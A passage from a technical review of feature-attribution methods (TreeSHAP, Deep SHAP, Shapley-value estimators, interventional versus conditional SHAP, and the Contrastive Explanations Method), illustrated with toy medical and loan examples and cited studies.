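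Later versions are faster still. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) made the running time proportional to the tree's depth instead of the square of the depth, although *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) warns that this version is numerically unstable. Another variant of TreeSHAP fills in unknown features with values from a set of background examples, which is slow when that set is large. In *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic*, Nadel and Wettenstein (2025) explained three million rows against five million background examples in 162 seconds on an ordinary processor and 16 seconds on a graphics processor. The fastest earlier method on any hardware needed 44 minutes.

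Shapley values are harder to compute for neural networks. Nadel and Wettenstein note that the problem is #P-hard, so an efficient exact method almost certainly doesn't exist. Deep SHAP approximates the values instead. It calculates SHAP values for the network's small components, which is easy, and combines them backwards from the output using the chain rule from calculus. This treats each component as if it were linear between the starting point and the actual input.

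*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes Deep SHAP as exact for networks built from weighted sums and ReLUs (units that replace negative numbers with zero), provided that there is a single fixed baseline. A counterexample is a small network whose output is a + b − 1, or zero if that is negative. When the input a = 2, b = 1 is explained against a baseline of zeros, the Shapley values are 1.5 for a and 0.5 for b, but Deep SHAP gives 1.33 and 0.67. These values still add up to the output of 2, but they divide it incorrectly, and in a deep network such errors could build up from layer to layer.

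| Procedure | Works on | Cost of one explanation | Exact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | Any model | At least one query per sampled copy, out of 2^M copies | Only if it covers every copy |
| Linear SHAP | Weighted sums | One multiplication per feature | Yes, for independent features |
| TreeSHAP | Trees and tree ensembles | About T × L × D² steps, for T trees with L leaves and depth D | Yes, given how it fills in absent features |
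| Deep SHAP | Neural networks | About one forward and one backward pass per baseline | Usually not |

### Better estimates from the same number of queries

A bank that rents its model still has to sample, and several groups have looked for better ways to do it. Kernel SHAP chooses copies with a probability proportional to their weight, so it mostly draws those that are nearly full or nearly empty. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, instead choose a size, with every size equally likely, and then pick a random copy of that size. Their method is based on *leverage scores*, which measure how much each data point can influence a regression. They proved that the number of queries needed for a nearly optimal fit grows only slightly faster than the number of features.

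On eight data sets, with ten queries per feature, their method had about half the error of the tuned version of Kernel SHAP in the standard software. The gain varied a lot, with average error falling by 92% on California housing data and by 29% on data from a US national health survey.

Much of the accuracy of the tuned version comes from *paired sampling*. Whenever the program queries a copy, it also queries the opposite copy, with the present and absent features swapped. In Musco and Witter's tests, this cut the error of their method by a factor of about four or more. Researchers used paired sampling for years without a general explanation of why it worked so well. Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026) proved in *PolySHAP* that paired sampling gives exactly the same answer as a larger regression with an extra term for every pair of features, without having to fit those terms.

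Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, found a more general reason. Shapley values depend only on the differences between the scores of opposite copies, so whatever the two scores have in common cancels out. This is also why the sickness score for a single symptom made no difference earlier. "Fever only" and "cough only" are opposite copies, and both score 5.

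The most accurate recent estimators fit the sampled scores with a model more flexible than a weighted sum. Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, fit an ensemble of trees, compute its Shapley values exactly, and then use the remaining errors to correct the result. With 40 queries per feature, their method's average error was 6.5 times lower than Kernel SHAP's and 3.4 times lower than that of Musco and Witter's method. With few queries it did worse than Kernel SHAP, because the trees had too little data to learn from. The comparison may also slightly overstate the method's advantage, because for the larger data sets the model under explanation was itself a forest, which an ensemble of trees should be good at imitating.

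OddSHAP, the method that Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues built on their result, had the best average rank among eleven estimators at roughly 100 queries per feature. It came first on all four tasks with 60 or more features, but other methods beat it on the four with fewer. *Adalina* (Li, Yu and Low, 2026) adapts to the model as it runs and uses little memory. *ShaplEIG* (Rundel, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2026) uses the previous answers to choose each query, which helps when every query requires retraining a model.

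These gains are all in how closely the estimates match the exact Shapley values. A doctor who wants to know what will happen if the fever goes away learns no more from +1.000 than from a rough estimate of +1.

### Do people divide credit the same way?

Lundberg and Lee assumed that a good explanation should match what people say about a model they understand, so they asked crowd workers to divide credit in two toy problems.

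Thirty people saw the sickness score and divided the 2 points between fever and cough. Another 52 read a story about three men who together earn $1 for each question the best of them gets right, and divided the money among the men. The first man gets five right, the second four and the third none, so they earn $5. SHAP gives them $3, $2 and nothing. The first man's $3 is the average of the $5 he adds if he joins before the second man and the $1 he adds if he joins after. In both problems, the participants' answers agreed much better with SHAP than with the other methods tested, LIME and DeepLIFT (which Deep SHAP builds on).

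The fever question is a weak test of Shapley's rule because the two symptoms are interchangeable, so any even-handed division that adds up to 2 must give each +1. The answers suggest that people like the numbers to add up and like equal treatment, but they don't show whether people prefer Shapley's rule to a simple equal split. The question about the three men is a better test because the men's contributions differ, but Lundberg and Lee show only the most common answer, not how many people gave it.

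In a follow-up, Lundberg, Erion and Lee showed 34 crowd workers the first of their disease-risk trees and asked them to divide a rise of 60 points between fever and cough. The most popular answer was 30 each, as in SHAP, but the test had a similar weakness because fever and cough are interchangeable in that tree too. The 2019 study by Lundberg and colleagues extended the comparison to 12 scenarios with simple models, and Shapley-based methods matched the consensus in all of them.

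Even a larger sample would leave a problem with the question itself. Asking how to split $5 invites people to think about fair pay. Someone can find $3, $2 and nothing perfectly fair and still be unable to predict what the group would earn without the second man. (It would still earn $5.)

The last experiment in the 2017 paper tested the explanations against a model instead of people. Lundberg and Lee used each method to choose which pixels to erase from a handwritten 8 so that a digit-recognition network would classify it as a 3. Across 20 images, methods with closer estimates of the SHAP values shifted the network's output further towards 3. This result is more relevant to faithfulness than the crowd workers' answers, although 20 images of one digit is a very small sample.

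### From one prediction to the whole model

To see which features matter to a model overall, users usually compute SHAP values for everyone in a data set, drop the minus signs, and average the values for each feature. A bar chart of the averages then ranks the features. Dropping the signs keeps positive and negative effects from canceling out, but it also means the chart can't show whether a feature raises or lowers the score.

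Suppose there are equal numbers of the four kinds of patient, and the starting point is again "no symptoms". Fever's SHAP value is 5 for the patient with only a fever, 1 for the patient with both symptoms, and 0 for the other two. The average is 1.5, and cough's average is the same. No patient has a value of 1.5, and the chart doesn't show that adding a fever can lower the score.

Averages also combine the size of an effect with how common it is. A feature that adds 10 points for one person in a hundred gets the same bar as one that adds a tenth of a point for everybody, even though the first could be a dangerous test result that decides a few patients' treatment and the second could be safe to ignore.

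*Summary plots* keep this information by drawing one dot per person for each feature, positioned by its SHAP value and coloured by the feature's value. Lundberg, Erion and Lee made one for a model that predicts the risk of death, trained on 9,932 people from the US health survey. It shows that systolic blood pressure has a large effect only for the minority of people with high readings. For many measurements, the dots stretch far towards higher risk but hardly at all towards lower risk, so an extreme value can greatly raise the model's estimate but not greatly reduce it.

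A second kind of plot shows a single feature, with its value along one axis and its SHAP value along the other. In the same model, people with identical blood pressure got quite different SHAP values for it. Colouring the dots by age showed that this was because high blood pressure raised the predicted risk more in younger people. A bar chart would hide this difference because it shows only one number for each feature.

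Averaging can hide faults too. In their 2019 study, Lundberg and colleagues simulated deploying a model that predicts how long hospital procedures will take, and swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13 partway through. The swap was not noticeable in the model's overall error. They then used SHAP to divide the error, instead of the prediction, among the features, and the plot for room 6 clearly showed when the labels had changed.

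## What do the methods assume when they remove or change a feature?

SHAP's formula uses the model's score when only some features are present, and LIME's altered copies also leave features out. But most models can't run on an incomplete input. If a bank's model expects an income, getting a score "without income" requires putting some other number in that column. The same problem arises when CEM tests whether part of an input is enough to keep the predicted class. The filled-in input may be one that never occurs, such as a photograph with grey holes or a 19-year-old listed as retired, but the model's score for it still goes into the explanation.

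### What replaces a missing feature

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes 26 explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP, as combinations of three choices: how to remove features, which behaviour of the model to measure, and how to summarise the results. LIME and Kernel SHAP both measure the prediction score but remove features differently. CEM, which is not one of the 26, also needs a replacement value.

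| Method | What replaces a missing feature |
|---|---|
| LIME, text | Nothing (the word disappears) |
| LIME, photographs | A grey patch |
| LIME, tables | A random value from a different bin |
| Kernel SHAP | The value from a random row of background data |
| TreeSHAP without background data | An average over both branches of the tree |
| CEM | A "no signal" value that the user chooses |

None of these replacements is neutral. Deleting "not" from "not good" turns a complaint into praise. A grey patch hides a white snowfield but barely changes a grey road, so the road may get little credit even if the model relies on it. For CEM, black is a natural "no signal" value in a picture of a white digit on a black background. A loan application has no such obvious value, since even zero late payments counts in the applicant's favour.

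Covert and colleagues propose that a method has removed a feature only if the resulting score does not depend on the feature's original value. LIME fails this test on tabular data. If an applicant's income is in the lowest quarter, LIME replaces it with a value from the upper three quarters, and if it is in the highest quarter, with a value from the lower three. The score "without income" therefore still depends on the applicant's income. Blurring part of a photograph, as some other methods do, also fails because a large object such as a mountain remains visible.

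Training a separate model for every set of features would avoid replacement values. With ten features, this would require 1,024 models, only one of which would be the model the user wanted to understand.

### Compared with whom?

The *baseline* is the value, or distribution of values, that stands in for a missing feature. Changing it can reverse an explanation. In the earlier example of a bank that adds 2 points per thousand of income, an applicant earning 40,000 got +20 for income because the average applicant earns 30,000. If the baseline is approved applicants, who earn 50,000 on average, she gets −20 instead. An applicant who earns the baseline average gets zero for income, however heavily the model weights it.

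Both numbers for the first applicant are correct. Her income helps explain why she scored higher than the typical applicant and why she scored lower than the typical approved one. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, cite research showing that people usually want to know why one thing happened *rather than another*. SHAP values explain why the model gave this score rather than the average score, but Kumar and colleagues point out that the average may not be an outcome anyone would expect. For example, no patient has the average sickness score of 3. A bank that shows Bob his SHAP values should at least tell him which group it compared him with.

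### One fact in two columns

Choosing a replacement is harder when features are correlated. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) give a simple example in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. A model has two inputs, x1 and x2, and outputs x1. In the data, x2 always equals x1, and each is 0 or 1 with equal chance. For the input (1, 1), the model outputs 1. Its average output is 0.5, so SHAP divides the difference of 0.5 between the two features.

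SHAP commonly fills in a missing feature in one of two ways. *Interventional* SHAP draws the feature's value from the background data, regardless of the known features. *Conditional* SHAP draws it only from cases that match the known features.

| | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Average output, nothing known | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average output, only x1 = 1 known | 1 | 1 |
| Average output, only x2 = 1 known | 0.5 | 1 |
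| Output, both known | 1 | 1 |
| **Credit to x1** | **0.5** | **0.25** |
| **Credit to x2** | **0** | **0.25** |

Conditional and interventional SHAP differ only when x2 alone is known. Conditional SHAP then sets x1 to 1, its only possible value, while interventional SHAP still draws 0 or 1 with equal probability. As a result, conditional SHAP gives half the credit to x2, which the model never uses. Interventional SHAP avoids this, but half of its random draws produce the impossible inputs (1, 0) or (0, 1).

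In 2017, Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values using conditional averages. These are hard to compute, so Kernel SHAP approximates them by assuming that the features are independent, which gives the interventional version. Researchers have disagreed ever since about whether the conditional or the interventional version is correct.

### Setting a value and learning a value

Janzing and colleagues think the mistake was in the definition. They treat a model as a device whose inputs someone can set, and they want an explanation to describe what setting them does. Setting x2 to 1 doesn't change the output, but *learning* that x2 is 1 reveals something about x1, and conditional SHAP gives x2 credit for that information. Their argument doesn't require knowing what causes what in the outside world. Whether income causes debt or debt limits income, the numbers entered into the model cause its output.

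They also tested both versions on models that are weighted sums, where they took a feature's true contribution to be its weight times the difference between its value and its average. Interventional SHAP came much closer to this, which was largely to be expected because it gives exactly this formula for a weighted sum.

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, by contrast accepted the conditional definition and looked for better ways to compute it. Their best method uses similar training examples when up to three features are known, and otherwise assumes that the features follow a joint bell curve. In a simulation with ten features, its average error was 0.199, compared with 1.182 for Kernel SHAP. These errors measure distance from the conditional values, so this test couldn't have favoured the interventional version either.

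Aas and colleagues show that the choice matters in practice. They explained a model that predicts mortgage default from 28 features of customers' bank transactions, and added up the SHAP values within each of 12 groups of correlated features. For one customer, the group that raised the predicted risk most under their method lowered it most under Kernel SHAP.

### Behaviour on inputs that never occur

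The best argument for conditioning is that a model's behaviour on impossible inputs can be close to arbitrary, because nothing in its training controlled it. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with handwritten digits. Interventional SHAP keeps some pixels from one digit and takes the rest from another, and the result often doesn't look like a digit.

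They then tested both versions on an artificial problem where they knew the correct explanation from how they had made the data. Each case had 20 readings, normally all near 0 or all near 1. In one case out of a hundred, the first five readings were near the opposite value from the rest. A model trained to detect these outliers found all of them, and a correct explanation should give its five largest values to those five readings. Interventional SHAP failed to do this for a quarter of the outliers when there was very little noise, and for two thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional SHAP made far fewer errors. Mixing readings from different cases creates new outliers, so interventional SHAP was partly explaining the model's response to outliers that the method itself had created. An outlier detector is probably close to the worst case for this problem, because it is trained to react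 to unusual combinations.

Frye and colleagues also point out that two models can agree on every real input and still get different interventional explanations. Suppose the model in the two-column example changes from x1 to x1 + 10(x1 − x2). The added term is always zero on real data, so the predictions for real inputs stay the same. But for the input (1, 1), interventional SHAP now gives +5.5 to x1 and −5 to x2, while conditional SHAP still gives 0.25 to each.

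The values +5.5 and −5 are absurd as explanations of why the model made its actual predictions. But a developer might find them useful, because they show that a typing error in one column could change the output from 1 to 11.

Conditional SHAP also has a drawback, because it requires estimating how the features depend on one another. Frye and colleagues' more accurate method trains a second neural network to predict the first model's output from incomplete inputs. The explanation then depends on this network too, which is as hard to interpret as the model being explained.

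### True to the model or true to the data

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that both versions are useful, interventional values for being true to the model and conditional values for being true to the data.

To illustrate being true to the model, they trained a logistic regression on data from the lending site LendingClub to predict who would default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by SHAP value, then reset up to ten of them to the average, one after another. The interventional ranking reduced the predicted risk much more than the conditional one, because conditional SHAP gives credit to features that the model barely uses, and resetting those hardly changes the prediction. This result was almost guaranteed, since for a logistic regression the interventional value directly measures how much resetting a feature changes the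 score. It is still the relevant result for Bob, because he needs to know what would change the bank's decision.

To study explanations that are true to the data, Chen and colleagues used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a Lasso model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the others. Conditional SHAP values identified more of the 40 genes than interventional values did, because they gave credit to genes that the model had ignored. However, interventional values did about as well after Chen and colleagues switched to a regression that shares weight among correlated genes. Fitting that regression took seconds, while the main calculation for the conditional values took six hours. A biologist may therefore do better to change the model than to switch to conditional values.

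Credit for unused features could also help to detect bias. When Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths without using body mass index (BMI), conditional SHAP still gave BMI some credit because it is correlated with features such as waist size. Conditional SHAP might similarly show that a lender's model relies on a stand-in for race. However, an explanation that raises no concern is weak evidence of fairness. Popoola and Sheppard (2026) note in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that someone can build a discriminatory model whose LIME and SHAP explanations look innocuous.

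Kumar and colleagues accept neither version and call the choice a catch-22. They object to interventional SHAP because it can create impossible inputs. For example, a loan table might include debt, income and the ratio between them, and the ratio can't change while debt and income stay the same.

They object that conditional SHAP's attributions depend on which columns someone chooses to count as features. Suppose a bank approves only people with both a job and a clean credit record, and half of all applicants have each, independently. For an applicant with both, conditional SHAP gives each feature 0.375. If the bank adds a second column with the same credit information, the job gets 0.417 and each credit column gets 0.167. The job now looks more important than credit, even though the bank's decisions haven't changed.

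Neither objection matters when the features are independent, because the two versions then give the same values. Aas and colleagues say that independent features are very rare in real data. They suggest adding up the values of correlated features. This helps in the two-column example, where both versions give a total of 0.5, but the totals had to match because the group contains every feature. In their mortgage data, the two versions still gave different group totals.

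Lundberg and Lee, who developed SHAP, have argued for both. They co-authored the paper by Chen and colleagues, which favors being true to the model for most uses of explanations. Later in 2020, they and Covert argued that conditioning is the only way of removing features that is consistent with the standard rules of probability. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) proposes reporting the effect of the model and the effect of the correlations separately. In the two-column example, this could mean splitting x2's 0.25 into 0 from the model and 0.25 from its link to x1. This would make the disagreement visible, but users would have twice as many numbers to read. As recently as July 2026, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* described how to fill in missing features as often the most consequential choice in this kind of explanation.

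### What the software computes

Most users get the interventional version without choosing it, because it is the default in the standard SHAP package, as Covert and colleagues report. Kernel SHAP takes all the missing values from the same background row, so they are realistic together but not necessarily when combined with the known features.

*Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) reports that, for tree models, the SHAP package uses the interventional version whenever the user provides background data. Without background data, older SHAP documentation gives the default as the *path-dependent* version, which averages over both branches. The current documentation lists the default as "auto". The shapiq package uses the path-dependent version by default, so two analysts using different packages can explain the same forest with default settings and get different numbers.

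Path-dependent TreeSHAP only roughly approximates conditional SHAP values, although some papers class it as conditional. A tree that never splits on x2 contains no information about how x2 relates to x1, so in the two-column example TreeSHAP gives x1 the full 0.5 and x2 nothing, just as interventional SHAP does. In the ten-feature simulation by Aas and colleagues, its error was 1.181, almost identical to Kernel SHAP's. Frye and colleagues also found that its results roughly followed the interventional ones but gave extra credit to features that the trees split on early. Analysts who need conditional values need a method designed to estimate them.

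### What CEM's autoencoder is meant to repair

CEM can also produce unrealistic inputs, because it searches for a small change that alters the predicted class. For a neural network that classifies handwritten digits, a few scattered specks may be enough to change the prediction from 3 to 5, but a person would learn nothing from them about what separates the two digits.

To discourage such answers, Dhurandhar and colleagues added an *autoencoder*, a neural network that compresses an input and then tries to reconstruct it. Because it learns from real examples, it usually reconstructs a normal digit well and a strange one badly. CEM adds a penalty to its search:

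γ · ‖z − AE(z)‖²

Here z is the input CEM is evaluating, AE(z) is the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and γ is a weight the user sets. The penalty grows as the reconstruction differs more from z, which pushes the search towards inputs that resemble the training data.

The autoencoder can make CEM include a feature in its explanation that the model never uses. In the two-column example, suppose the input is (0, 0) and the predicted class is the value of x1. The smallest addition that changes the class is to switch on x1 alone, which gives the impossible input (1, 0). An autoencoder that has only seen equal pairs might reconstruct this as (0.5, 0.5), for a penalty of 0.5γ. Switching on both features is a bigger change but has no autoencoder penalty, so if γ is large enough, CEM will include x2 in its explanation. Conditional SHAP has the same tradeoff between making explanations realistic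 and limiting them to features the model uses.

The penalty makes strange inputs less likely but doesn't rule them out, and it is only as good as the autoencoder. It also can't correct a badly chosen "no signal" value. If the user sets zero late payments as "no signal", CEM will treat a spotless record as missing information. The penalty doesn't prevent this because an application with no late payments is a normal input for the autoencoder.

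## How does the Contrastive Explanations Method find what must be present and absent?

A doctor who asks why a patient has flu usually has an alternative in mind, such as pneumonia. She needs a fact that separates the two, like the absence of chills in the example from Dhurandhar and colleagues. Such a fact gives her a *contrastive explanation*, which *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) defines as an answer to the question "why did this happen, and not that?", a formulation from the computer scientist Tim Miller. *Generating Contrastive Explanations with Monotonic Attribute Functions* (Luss, Chen and colleagues, 2019) reports that Miller surveyed 250 papers from philosophy and social science and found contrastive explanations to be among the most important that people give.

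CEM explains that an input belongs to its class because some features, the pertinent positive, are present and others, the pertinent negative, are absent.

The terms "pertinent positive" and "pertinent negative" are easy to misread. A negative coefficient in LIME marks a feature that counts against the prediction, whereas a pertinent negative is a feature whose absence supports it. The Alan Turing Institute's catalogue entry *Contrastive Explanation Method* describes pertinent negatives as features that can be removed to change the prediction. In its loan example, removing late payments is the pertinent negative and adding £5,000 of income is the pertinent positive. Under CEM's definitions, the extra income is the pertinent negative, because adding it changes the class, and removing the late payments is neither.

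### Two searches with opposite limits

CEM finds each half of the explanation by minimising a sum of penalties. Let x₀ be the input and t₀ its predicted class. For the pertinent negative, CEM looks for a change δ that minimises

c · f_neg(δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖x₀ + δ − AE(x₀ + δ)‖₂²

where δ may only add to the input. In a picture of a white digit on black, it can brighten pixels but not darken them. The first term rewards a change of class:

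f_neg(δ) = max{ score of t₀ − highest score of any other class, −κ }

The model computes these scores for the altered input x₀ + δ. Suppose a network gives a picture a score of 9 for "3" and 4 for "5", the next-highest class, a difference of 5. After CEM adds a short stroke at the top, the scores might be 4 and 6, a difference of −2. The confidence margin κ sets how far the new class's score must exceed the original's. If κ is 1, the term stops falling at −1, so a stroke that increases the lead of "5" beyond 1 doesn't reduce the term any further. A function that goes flat past a threshold in this way is called a hinge loss.

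The two middle terms form the *elastic net*, which keeps the change small. ‖δ‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the changes, and it pushes most of them to exactly zero. ‖δ‖₂² is the sum of their squares, so it mainly discourages large changes to single features. The last term is the autoencoder penalty, which users without a good autoencoder switch off by setting γ to zero. The weight c sets how much changing the class matters compared with the other terms.

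For the pertinent positive, CEM minimises

c · f_pos(δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖δ − AE(δ)‖₂²

f_pos(δ) = max{ highest score of any other class − score of t₀, −κ }

Here δ is the part of the input that CEM keeps, and the model scores δ by itself. CEM can dim a pixel but can't brighten it. The hinge loss now rewards keeping the original class.

"Minimal" in both searches means a small elastic-net penalty, not necessarily few features. With β = 0.1, the value in the 2018 experiments, changing one feature by 1 gives a penalty of 0.1 + 1 = 1.1. Changing ten features by 0.1 each gives 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. If both would change the class, CEM selects the ten-feature change, although most people would find the single-feature change easier to understand.

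### How the search runs

CEM's solver is projected FISTA (FISTA stands for "fast iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm"). For a pertinent negative, it works as follows:

1. Start with no change, so δ is zero everywhere.
2. Use the gradient to take a small step that lowers every term except β‖δ‖₁.
3. Move each entry of δ towards zero by β, and set it to zero if it was smaller than β. With β = 0.1, a change of 0.35 becomes 0.25 and a change of 0.07 disappears. This step takes care of the β‖δ‖₁ term.
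4. Move any forbidden value back to the nearest permitted one. For example, a change that would darken a pixel becomes zero.
5. Go a little further in the direction of the latest move, which speeds up the search, and return to step 2.

Dhurandhar and colleagues ran 1,000 rounds of this for each of nine values of c, starting at 0.1 and multiplying c by ten whenever a run failed to change the class. Of all the candidates that changed the class, CEM returns the one with the smallest elastic-net penalty. It uses the autoencoder to guide the search but not to make this final choice, so it may pass over a more realistic candidate for one with a smaller penalty.

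On all three of their data sets, Dhurandhar and colleagues found that pertinent positives kept the original class 100% of the time and pertinent negatives changed it 100% of the time. The selection rule guarantees this result, because CEM discards any candidate that fails to keep or change the class as required. It would be more informative to know how often the search finds no valid candidate.

### CEM on the urgency rule

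The two-symptom model has so few cases that we can check every addition and deletion by hand, without gradients. A patient is urgent if her score is at least 4, and "no signal" means that a symptom is absent.

| Patient | Urgent? | Pertinent positive | Pertinent negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| No symptoms | No | Nothing | Fever, or cough |
| Fever only | Yes | Fever | Cough |
| Cough only | Yes | Cough | Fever |
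| Both symptoms | No | Nothing | None exists |

CEM does very well on the patient with only a fever. Its explanation is that she is urgent because she has a fever and no cough, which matches the rule exactly. SHAP, with "no symptoms" as the starting point, gives her +5 for fever and 0 for cough. Those numbers are also correct, but they don't show that she would no longer be classed as urgent if she developed a cough.

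For the patient with both symptoms, CEM's explanation is empty. Her pertinent positive is the smallest part of her record that the model still classifies as not urgent. A patient with no symptoms isn't urgent either, so that part is empty. She also has no pertinent negative, because she already has every symptom in the model. A doctor would want to know that curing either symptom would make her urgent, but CEM can't report this because its search for a pertinent negative never removes anything. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) uses a broader definition, under which a contrastive explanation is any set of features whose values could be changed to alter the prediction while the rest stay fixed. Under this definition, the same patient has two contrastive explanations, fever alone and cough alone.

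Empty pertinent positives occur with every classifier, not just the toy model. Every classifier puts the blank input in some class, and for any input in that class, the smallest sufficient part is nothing. With only two classes, this affects one of the two possible predictions. Artelt and Hammer (2020), in *Efficient computation of contrastive explanations*, recommend showing only the pertinent negative in such cases, or forcing some features to stay in. They left the affected class out of their experiments. Requiring a larger confidence margin than the blank input achieves also gives a non-empty answer, but the features that then appear explain the model's confidence, not its choice of class.

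### Are pertinent positives necessary and sufficient?

Dhurandhar and colleagues describe the pertinent positive as both necessary and sufficient for the predicted class. According to a tutorial from AIX360, IBM's explanation toolkit, the classification would be different if any one feature in the pertinent positive were missing from the sample.

The features in a pertinent positive are not always necessary for the prediction. Suppose a bank approves anyone who has a high income or a guarantor, and an applicant has both. Each is enough by itself, so she has two pertinent positives, and she would still get the loan after losing either one. Artelt and Hammer note that even for a weighted-sum classifier, where they can compute the smallest sufficient set exactly, only the size of that set is unique. CEM returns one set without indicating that there are others. An applicant who reads "approved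 because of your income" may therefore worry needlessly about changing jobs.

A pertinent positive is sufficient only while every other feature has its "no signal" value. For example, a fever is enough for the model to classify a patient as urgent only if she has no cough. The explanation therefore depends on which value counts as no signal. Suppose most patients at a clinic have both symptoms, and the software uses the most common value of each feature as "no signal". For the patient with only a fever, the pertinent positive is now the absence of a cough, and the pertinent negative is the loss of her fever. The two symptoms have swapped roles, although the patient and the model haven't changed. The patient with both symptoms now has a pertinent negative too, because losing a symptom counts as an "addition".

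A pertinent positive can also be too small to be useful. Artelt and Hammer computed them for logistic regressions on four standard data sets, treating each feature's average value as "no signal". In every data set, including one with 30 measurements of breast tumours, a single feature was enough to keep the class. They regard this as a success because they wanted short explanations. But such an explanation shows only that the model would make the same prediction for a tumour with one of its actual measurements and 29 average ones. It leaves out most of what the doctor knows about the real tumour.

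### Digits, invoices and brain scans

Dhurandhar and colleagues tried CEM on three kinds of data. The first was handwritten digits, with a network that was right on 99.4% of test images. The pertinent negatives are easy to understand, such as a short horizontal line that would turn a 3 into a 5, or one that would close the top of a 4 and make it a 9.

For one image of a 2, CEM's pertinent positive was a small piece of the tail without the autoencoder, but a much thicker tail and more of the curve with it. The larger pertinent positive looks more like a reason for seeing a 2, and Dhurandhar and colleagues count it as an improvement. Yet the network needed only the small piece to predict "2", so the larger one shows more than the minimum. It is more plausible in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, but arguably less faithful.

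The second test used a network trained to sort a large company's invoices into low, medium and high risk. Experts looked at 45 invoices and judged whether each explanation suited the classification. One medium-risk invoice came from a registered vendor but was for a type of product that is easy to manipulate. CEM gave these two facts as the pertinent positive, and the vendor's absence from government lists of forbidden parties as the pertinent negative. An expert agreed that the invoice would have been blocked if the vendor had been on such a list.

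| Method | Explanations the experts accepted |
|---|---|
| CEM, pertinent positives | 90.3% |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 88.2% |
| LIME | 86.6% |
| CEM, pertinent negatives | 94.7% |

Layer-wise relevance propagation traces a network's output score back through its layers to the input features. CEM beat it by about one invoice in 45 and beat LIME by fewer than two. (No whole number of invoices out of 45 gives 90.3%, so the figures are probably averages over several experts.) Differences this small could easily be due to chance. The pertinent negatives scored highest, but there was no competing method to compare them with. The experts judged whether the reasons made sense to them, which tests plausibility but can't show whether the network used those reasons.

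The third test used brain scans of 147 people with autism and 146 without. CEM explained ten predictions, five of each class. In four of the five people whom the classifier labeled autistic, the pertinent positives were mostly connections involving the brain's visual network. In all five, the pertinent negatives tended to involve the default mode network, a group of regions that other studies had linked to autism. Relevance propagation picked out the visual network in only two of the five.

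Dhurandhar and colleagues treat the explanations' agreement with earlier neuroscience as evidence for CEM. But the classifier was right only about 61% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing, and a faithful explanation of a model that is often wrong needn't agree with neuroscience. The network also had only one layer, so comparing the explanations with its weights would have been a more direct check than comparing them with the literature.

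### Adversarial examples and counterfactuals

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered slightly, often in a way that people don't notice, to make a model misclassify it. CEM's search for pertinent negatives closely resembles the methods for creating adversarial examples, which are called attacks. Pin-Yu Chen, one of CEM's developers, had previously co-written an attack that also uses an elastic net. In Seldon's *alibi.explainers.cem module*, which documents an open-source version of CEM, the function that finds pertinent positives and negatives is named "attack".

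Dhurandhar and colleagues point to two differences between CEM and adversarial attacks. Most attacks add and delete features at the same time, whereas each CEM search does only one. Attackers also have no use for anything like a pertinent positive. The autoencoder is a further safeguard, but the researchers switched it off in two of the three experiments. This was reasonable for the invoices, because any combination of risk factors could occur. For the brain scans, they had too little data to train an autoencoder, so there was little to prevent CEM from returning connections that affected the classifier's decision but had no medical meaning.

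CEM is also close to *counterfactual explanations*, which describe a similar input that gets a different prediction, such as the same application with £5,000 more income. Artelt and Hammer show that finding a pertinent negative is a special case of finding a counterfactual. If x′ = x₀ + δ is the altered input, the smallest δ that changes the class gives the closest x′ in another class. CEM's pertinent negatives differ from other counterfactuals because δ may only add to the input. Artelt and Hammer's formulation drops this rule, so it would find an answer for the patient with both symptoms, who has no pertinent negative under CEM.

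The connection is useful because there are faster and more reliable ways to find counterfactuals for simple models than CEM's general-purpose search, which has several settings to tune and no guarantee of finding the smallest answer. Artelt and Hammer also give an exact method for finding the pertinent positives of a weighted-sum classifier. It computes how much each feature contributes to the predicted class, sorts the contributions, and keeps the largest until they are enough to produce that class. If no set of unaltered features is enough, it uses an approximate search instead.

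### Colour photographs and tables

For colour photographs, CEM-MAF, the extension by Luss and colleagues, adds attributes such as makeup or high cheekbones instead of brightening pixels. No pixel value in a colour photograph stands for "nothing", and brightening pixels doesn't add anything a person could name. The method uses one model to generate realistic faces and a separate classifier to detect each attribute, then looks for a similar face that has more attributes and belongs to a different class. For example, it attributed a network's "not smiling" classification to the absence of high cheekbones.

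These explanations are easy to read, but they depend on the attribute classifiers. Several mention an oval face, and the classifier for that attribute was right on only 63.7% of test images. The rule against removing things is only a penalty in this version, so the search can break it. In one case, it turned a woman's face into a man's partly by removing her fringe.

Pertinent positives from CEM-MAF revealed a problem with a model that classifies skin lesions. A single patch of the image was enough for the model to predict an ordinary mole, which Luss and colleagues attribute to heavy bias in the data. Needing so little of the image is a good reason to distrust a model, and LIME's list of weights wouldn't have shown this as directly.

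They also surveyed 200 people, who rated CEM-MAF as slightly more useful than LIME and Grad-CAM, a method that highlights image regions. The advantage came mainly from the pertinent negatives. However, participants read these as text and saw the other explanations as highlighted pictures, so they may simply have preferred text.

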